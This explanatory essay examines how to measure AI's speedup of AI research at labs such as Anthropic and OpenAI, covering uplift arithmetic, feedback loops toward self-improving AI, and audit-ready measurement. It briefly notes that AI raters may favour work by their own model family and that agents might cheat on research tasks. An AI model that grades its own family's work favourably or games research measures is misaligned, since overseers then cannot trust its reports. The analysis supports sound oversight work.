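Anthropic uses the test mainly to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. This holds only if nothing else is slowing progress down. Suppose the pace would have fallen from 15 points a year to 10 because the easy improvements had run out, but AI kept it at 15. The line would stay straight even though progress was 1.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

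### Separating AI's contribution from everything else

An upward bend is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a company's software progress doubles in a year while its research compute triples and hiring adds as much labour as making the existing staff 1.3 times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, compute contributes a factor of 1.64, which leaves 1.22 for labour. To contribute that much, labour must have risen by a factor of 1.44. Dividing by the 1.3 from hiring leaves an uplift from AI of only 1.1.

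Now suppose the remaining problems also became harder, so each advance took 1.5 times as much research effort. Total effort must then have tripled, and the same calculation gives an AI uplift of 2.3. The company would observe the same doubling in both cases, but AI would account for a factor of 1.06 in the first case and 1.58 in the second.

A company could in principle separate better software from bigger training runs by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples in a year, the same result takes a third of the compute. Estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different things:

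| Estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | What it covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining at small scale | 1.5x |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3x |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All stages of training | 3.5x |
| Ho (2026) | All stages of training | 10x |

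Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The highest estimate, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also includes later stages, where companies have recently made large gains, for example by training models to reason.

Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from the improvement that growth in training compute does not explain, so errors in the compute estimates affect the result. Cunningham and colleagues say that these estimates are uncertain for models since 2024, the period when AI might have begun to speed up research. This unexplained improvement also includes the effect of better training data, and Beren Millidge, a researcher they cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

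The choice of estimate affects how much uplift a doubling of overall progress would require. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, the software share of progress is the logarithm of efficiency growth divided by the sum of the two logarithms:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Software's share of progress | Researcher uplift needed to double overall progress |
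|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 38% | 10.5 |
| 3x | 42% | 9 |
| 3.5x | 45% | 8 |
| 10x | 60% | 6 |

The last column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. His two-thirds share for software gives the lower figure of 5.3 and fits best with the highest estimate of efficiency growth.

Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that software and training compute may not contribute separately to AI progress. If new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, part of their benefit depends on compute continuing to grow. In the extreme case, better algorithms would soon stop helping a company that could not buy more chips. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to grow. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for methods that work well on smaller runs.

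### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. This loop sustains an acceleration if

(return to research) × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1,

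where all three are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

For the first term, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both grow about threefold a year, so the first term is 1. For the third term, they use 6.5, the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of compute. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must add at least 15% to research effort. Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

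To see why this is the dividing line, suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 10%, which adds about 0.6 ECI points to the models. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by nearly 10%, just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate as further improvements become harder to find. With a larger rise in effort, progress speeds up by itself, and with a smaller one it slows unless the company adds people or chips.

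For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the 4x uplift from Anthropic's staff poll. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so even if the poll was right, the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

This conclusion depends on several rough inputs. Two considerations make it safer:

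- Research effort includes compute as well as labour. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold uplift raises effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% a point.
- Research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the bar above 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

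Others make it less safe. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the bar falls from 15% to about 7%, and the poll's 9% would exceed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If uplift went from 2 to 4 over only the last four points, the gain was about 17% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

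A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% a point, the product of the three terms is 0.56, so in the model each increase in efficiency produces a second one 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.32 times as large as the first, and so on. If staff and chips keep growing as before, algorithmic efficiency grows in the long run at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the rate it would without the loop. At 5% a point, it grows at about 1.4 times that rate. AI could therefore double a company's rate of software progress well before the feedback became self-sustaining.

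Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. If AI can improve only some of the computations that training needs, Amdahl's law limits the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a clear test, from the broad abilities that matter for most other work. Progress could accelerate only in the narrow abilities.

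There is some evidence that today's agents run out of useful improvements quickly. In a METR study, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. Human improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, but the returns fell much more slowly as spending increased. Running more agents may therefore be a poor substitute for hiring more researchers on such tasks, even when the agents' first results are impressive.

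Naam takes the sceptical view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If newer models were contributing much more to research, we would expect them to do better on these tasks, so flat results would be evidence against rapidly strengthening feedback.

The tests are only indirect evidence about pace. They measure what a model achieves on set tasks, whereas much of the uplift so far comes from researchers who direct agents and correct their mistakes. The two METR researchers discuss several bottlenecks that could keep an acceleration from lasting, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. A modest speedup would also be easy to miss. If AI made overall progress 1.2 times as fast, as Greenblatt's guess about Mythos Preview implies, the best ECI score would rise by only about 3 extra points in a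 year.

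## What a direct measurement would have to record

A direct measurement would count research results and record the people, time and computing power that went into them. None of the company figures described so far does this. Readers can only guess from merged code, staff polls and benchmark scores how much research got done.

| What to record | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| Finished results that survive replication or enter the production training recipe | Wordy code and abandoned experiments count as output |
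| The value of each result, scored by people who don't know whether the team used AI | Trivial results count in full, and opinions about AI affect the scores |
| Reversals, repairs and review time | Faulty work counts as output, and its cost to colleagues goes unnoticed |
| The dates of each step from idea to trusted result | A team looks faster only because it runs more projects side by side |
| Staff and compute | Gains from hiring and new chips look like gains from AI |
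| Scores from raters independent of the model | A model may favour work by its own family |
| The output of similar people with less AI, or none | Everything that changed over the year looks like an effect of AI |

### The unit and its value

A result would count once someone other than its author has replicated it, or once the company has adopted it in the recipe for its production models (the data, algorithms and settings used to train them). Adoption is good evidence because companies have little reason to risk an expensive training run on a change they don't trust. Replication covers results that never enter a recipe, such as a finding about when models deceive people.

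The company would also have to register every project at the start. Otherwise a team could launch a hundred agent projects and report only the ten that worked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI-written conference papers, since a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

A plain count treats a change that saves 0.1% of training compute the same as one that saves half. The company could measure the saving from a change to the training recipe by training models with and without it. Other results need expert judgment, which is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the variation in scores was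 subjective. If half of the variation in a single rater's scores is subjective, and raters err independently, averaging four raters' scores would reduce the subjective share to a fifth.

Raters may also recognise AI-written work from its style. To prevent this, an editor can summarise every result in the same format. The raters can then guess which teams used AI, and if they do no better than chance, the blinding worked.

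At a company where everyone uses AI, the raters would have to compare results from different years instead. Old results often look obvious in hindsight, so raters may score them too low and make recent progress look faster than it was. They would need to judge each result against what researchers knew at the time.

### A test on two unpublished papers

An experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows how much the choice of unit matters. They gave AI agents the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

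The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for running experiments. They did almost all the engineering themselves, from repairing broken computing environments to producing finished papers. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

| What someone might count | The agents' output |
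|---|---|
| Experiments and robustness checks | Hundreds |
| Complete manuscripts | 2 |
| Technical obstacles overcome without human help | All but one |
| Papers the original authors would accept | 0 |

The original authors had worked on their questions for months. If one question took four months, counting manuscripts would make the agent appear about 20 times faster, even though it had made no substantial progress on that question.

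Rerunning the agents' code wouldn't have exposed the problem either. The agents supplied code to reproduce their results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat, but the agents' reasoning was faulty. In the project on changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. A useful replication would therefore have to rerun the experiments and also test the conclusion on new data or with a better method.

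The test also supports the use of independent raters. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper mostly returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the authors' verdicts. It raised many of the authors' objections but mixed them with minor complaints. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

The agents did produce a few minor findings that interested the authors. For example, training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely. A finding like this would earn a little credit under value scores if it replicated, but none under a simple accept-or-reject decision.

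Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the papers were bad enough that modest bias would probably not have changed the verdicts, and an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

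The result is weak evidence about uplift, because the agents worked alone. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that AI can speed up research by shortening researchers' feedback loops, for instance by writing code, monitoring experiments and spotting anomalies. The same engineering might have been useful to a researcher who had noticed the weak datasets on the first day. To measure uplift, a company would have to score the results of people working with AI and compare them with what they would have achieved without it.

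### Charging for rework and review

When AI introduces a bug and someone fixes it, most activity counts go up twice. A 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, gives this as a reason not to treat commits or completed tasks as progress. A direct measurement would subtract results that later fail and count the time spent on review and repair, including by other teams, as part of the effort.

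Here is an invented example:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Results announced | 21 | 36 |
| Results later withdrawn | 1 | 6 |
| Hours of research | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Hours of review and repair | 500 | 2,500 |
| Lasting results per 1,000 hours | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The number of announced results rises by a factor of 1.71, but lasting results per hour rise by only 1.25.

The company also needs to check each result for errors over the same length of time. If it checks in December, it has had eleven months to find errors in January's results and only one month for November's. If output is rising, recent work will look too reliable. The company could instead count withdrawals within six months of each result. Chan and colleagues also propose recording how serious each defect was and whether anyone found it before the work went into production. They warn that errors in scientific papers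 may take a long time to be found.

### The time from idea to trusted result

Suppose a team has ten projects under way and each takes five months, so it finishes two a month. With AI agents, it runs twenty at once, each still taking five months, and finishes four a month. Its output has doubled, but a line of research where each new idea depends on the result of the last one is no faster than before.

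The company should therefore record when someone proposes an idea, runs the first experiment, obtains a result and gets it replicated or adopted. These dates would also show where work is delayed. If experiments now take half as long but finished results wait twice as long for review, faster experiments may not have helped much.

Looking only at finished projects makes recent work seem faster than it is. Suppose half of a company's projects take three months and half take twelve. Of the projects that began six months ago, only the three-month ones have finished, so the average duration appears to be three months when it is 7.5. A fairer measure is the share of ideas registered in a given month that become trusted results within a year. This takes a year to measure, and the company may have replaced its AI models several times by then.

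### Counterfactuals inside a laboratory

Even a perfect record of results wouldn't show what people would have produced without AI. For example, Epoch AI has data on 41 contributors to a public software project. They produced work estimated at 12 or more hours of engineering effort on 7% of working days in the third quarter of 2025 and 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says this increase suggests uplift but isn't causal evidence.

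**Staggered access.** A laboratory could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams a few weeks before the rest. *Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) uses a similar comparison outside a laboratory. Among 5,838 developers on GitHub, it compares those who had started using Claude Code with those who hadn't yet. Adoption raised the number of commits by an estimated 41 a month.

But those developers chose when to start using Claude Code. Someone who adopts it in the same week they begin a big project would have made more commits anyway. Random assignment would remove this problem, but teams with early access could still help the others by sharing code, or hold them back by using up shared compute. The comparison would also measure only the new model's advantage over the old one.

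A few weeks is also too short to see many results. If a laboratory produces 90 validated results a year, each half of its staff produces about five in six weeks. An uplift of 1.2 would add only one more, which would be impossible to distinguish from chance. The laboratory could follow all the projects that began during the six weeks until they finish, but by then both halves would have the new model.

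**Randomized access for individuals.** Even large trials at companies can be noisy. In the three code-completion experiments described earlier, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) report a 26% rise in completed tasks with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Validated research results are much rarer than completed software tasks, so a trial that counted them would be noisier still.

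An outage cuts off all of a service's users at once, including those who would not have agreed to work without AI. But outages are usually short. In one complete failure of Anthropic's services, users lost access for around half an hour, according to Slashdot's *Developers Joke About 'Coding Like Cavemen' As AI Service Suffers Major Outage*. That is about 0.3% of a 160-hour working month, so even if all work had stopped, the effect on monthly output would have been too small to detect. People can also switch to another company's model or do something else until the service returns.

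OpenAI's safety restrictions in the summer of 2026 lasted longer, but they limited the research itself. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter controls. Compute use for one kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted. A drop in results during those weeks would mostly reflect interrupted training rather than the loss of AI assistance.

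A laboratory could pay randomly chosen researchers to work without AI for a month. This comes closest to the comparison needed to measure uplift, but it is expensive. Fifty researchers at $2,400 a day each cost $2.4 million over a month of 20 working days. If their uplift is 2, the laboratory loses half of their usual output, worth $1.2 million at cost. If it is 4, the laboratory loses three quarters, worth $1.8 million.

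People may also refuse to work without AI, as they did in METR's second trial, and a shorter trial couldn't include a whole research project. Researchers who lose AI may also do worse than they did before they had it, because they may be out of practice and their tools and code may now assume that an agent will do the work. The trial would then overstate how much AI has raised their productivity.

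Published research offers few examples to follow. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. Nine measured the time taken to complete tasks, four measured commits and one measured lines of code, none of which is a validated research result.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented laboratory has no comparison group, but keeps good records of its results and inputs. In one year, its validated results rise from 40 to 90, adjusted for value, while its staff grow 1.3-fold and its compute for experiments doubles. With Greenblatt's rough exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the extra inputs explain a factor of

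1.3^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.155 × 1.366 = 1.58.

Results rose by a factor of 2.25, which leaves 2.25/1.58 = 1.43 unexplained. If all of this is due to AI making researchers more productive, their uplift is

1.43^(1/0.55) = 1.9.

This last condition is doubtful because the remainder includes everything the laboratory didn't measure. The laboratory may have borrowed ideas from other companies, improved its ordinary software or hired better researchers. The problems left to solve may also have become harder, in which case the remainder understates AI's contribution.

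| Assumption | Factor left for AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| AI explains the whole remainder | 1.43 | 1.9 |
| Other improvements made research 1.15 times as productive | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Each result now takes 1.2 times as much effort | 1.71 | 2.7 |
| Exponents of 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute | 1.28 | 2.3 |
| Exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute | 1.52 | 1.8 |

The exponents matter less than one might expect because two effects partly cancel. A lower exponent on labour means that the extra compute explains more of the rise, but also that a larger uplift is needed to explain any given remainder.

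Compute raises another difficulty, because a laboratory may buy more of it in response to AI. If the laboratory would have bought only 1.5 times as much compute without AI, AI's total contribution to the pace of results is 1.62 instead of 1.43. The uplift is still 1.9, because the additional contribution comes from the extra chips. Recording compute is also important for interpreting figures such as OpenAI's. Its experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

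METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI's share of the acceleration can change within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A laboratory that assumed AI explained a fixed share of the remainder could get the trend wrong.

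### Small numbers and rare breakthroughs

Chance alone makes the example much less precise. If results arrive independently, the ratio for a rise from 40 to 90 has a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 3.3. With the same inputs, the uplift could be anywhere from 1 to about 3.8. A laboratory with ten times as many results would narrow the uplift range to 1.5 to 2.4, but it might have to count much smaller improvements to find that many.

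Breakthroughs make the problem worse. Suppose every result is worth 1 point, except for one breakthrough worth 100. If the breakthrough comes in the second year, the yearly total rises from 40 to 189, a factor of 4.7. If it comes in the first year, the total falls from 139 to 90. The researchers may have been equally productive in both cases, and the difference may just be luck.

Leaving out the largest result would make the figure more stable, but it might also leave out most of the progress. The laboratory could publish the total with and without its largest results, and average over several years. It could also examine each breakthrough to find out whether AI suggested the idea, helped test it or made no difference. Even so, the laboratory could not tell from a single year's data whether AI makes breakthroughs more common.

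### When the measure becomes a target

People change their behaviour when they know what someone is counting. VibeCodeHQ, a website citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon ranked employees by their AI use on an internal leaderboard. Some ran agents excessively to climb the rankings, which raised costs without producing more work, and Amazon shut the leaderboard down.

Validated results are harder to inflate than AI use, but researchers could still inflate them by splitting one finding into three, avoiding risky questions, or pressing colleagues to adopt a change that makes little difference. Scoring results by value reduces the reward for splitting findings, but it could encourage researchers to exaggerate the value of their work. Keeping the measure out of pay and promotion decisions would help, as would letting outsiders choose which results to check closely.

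Companies also have reasons to favour certain numbers. Anthropic may want a high figure to impress investors, but a low one would keep it below the threshold in its safety policy. It could influence the figure without falsifying anything, for example by changing what counts as a result or which year serves as the baseline. Setting these definitions before anyone sees the data would make this harder.

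### Cost, confidentiality and independent audits

Scoring results would be fairly cheap for a large company. If four raters each spent three hours on each of the 130 results in the example, and half of the results also needed a 40-hour replication, the work would take 4,160 hours, or about two years for one person. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, this would cost $624,000, plus compute.

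Finding qualified raters may be harder than paying them. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took an expert days. Many of the people who understand the latest training methods work for the company or its competitors. Researchers from other teams at the company could do most of the scoring, while independent experts under confidentiality agreements rescore a random sample. If the independent experts' scores are consistently lower, the company's figure is probably too high.

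An auditor needs access to unreleased models as well as public ones. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. METR got data on internal models, along with staffing records, surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees, but Lorica notes that its access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models was restricted. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but its estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. A register of validated results would give auditors evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks.

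Publishing the evidence is a separate problem. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that what drives the speedup is commercially sensitive, and that disclosing it could help others go faster and increase the risks METR is worried about. METR did have the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed.

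The calculation for the invented laboratory uses only three ratios: 2.25 for results, 1.3 for staff and 2 for compute, so a company wouldn't have to reveal its methods. An auditor could publish the ratios after checking the full register, including failed projects, and choosing which results to rescore. They might still reveal something about a company's strategy, but much less than a description of its discoveries would. For more sensitive data, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

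Nonprofits such as METR, or the outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to host, could carry out these audits, but both currently need the company's consent. OpenAI says companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. If governments adopt such a requirement, they will have to specify what companies measure. Otherwise, a company could comply by publishing how much code it has merged.
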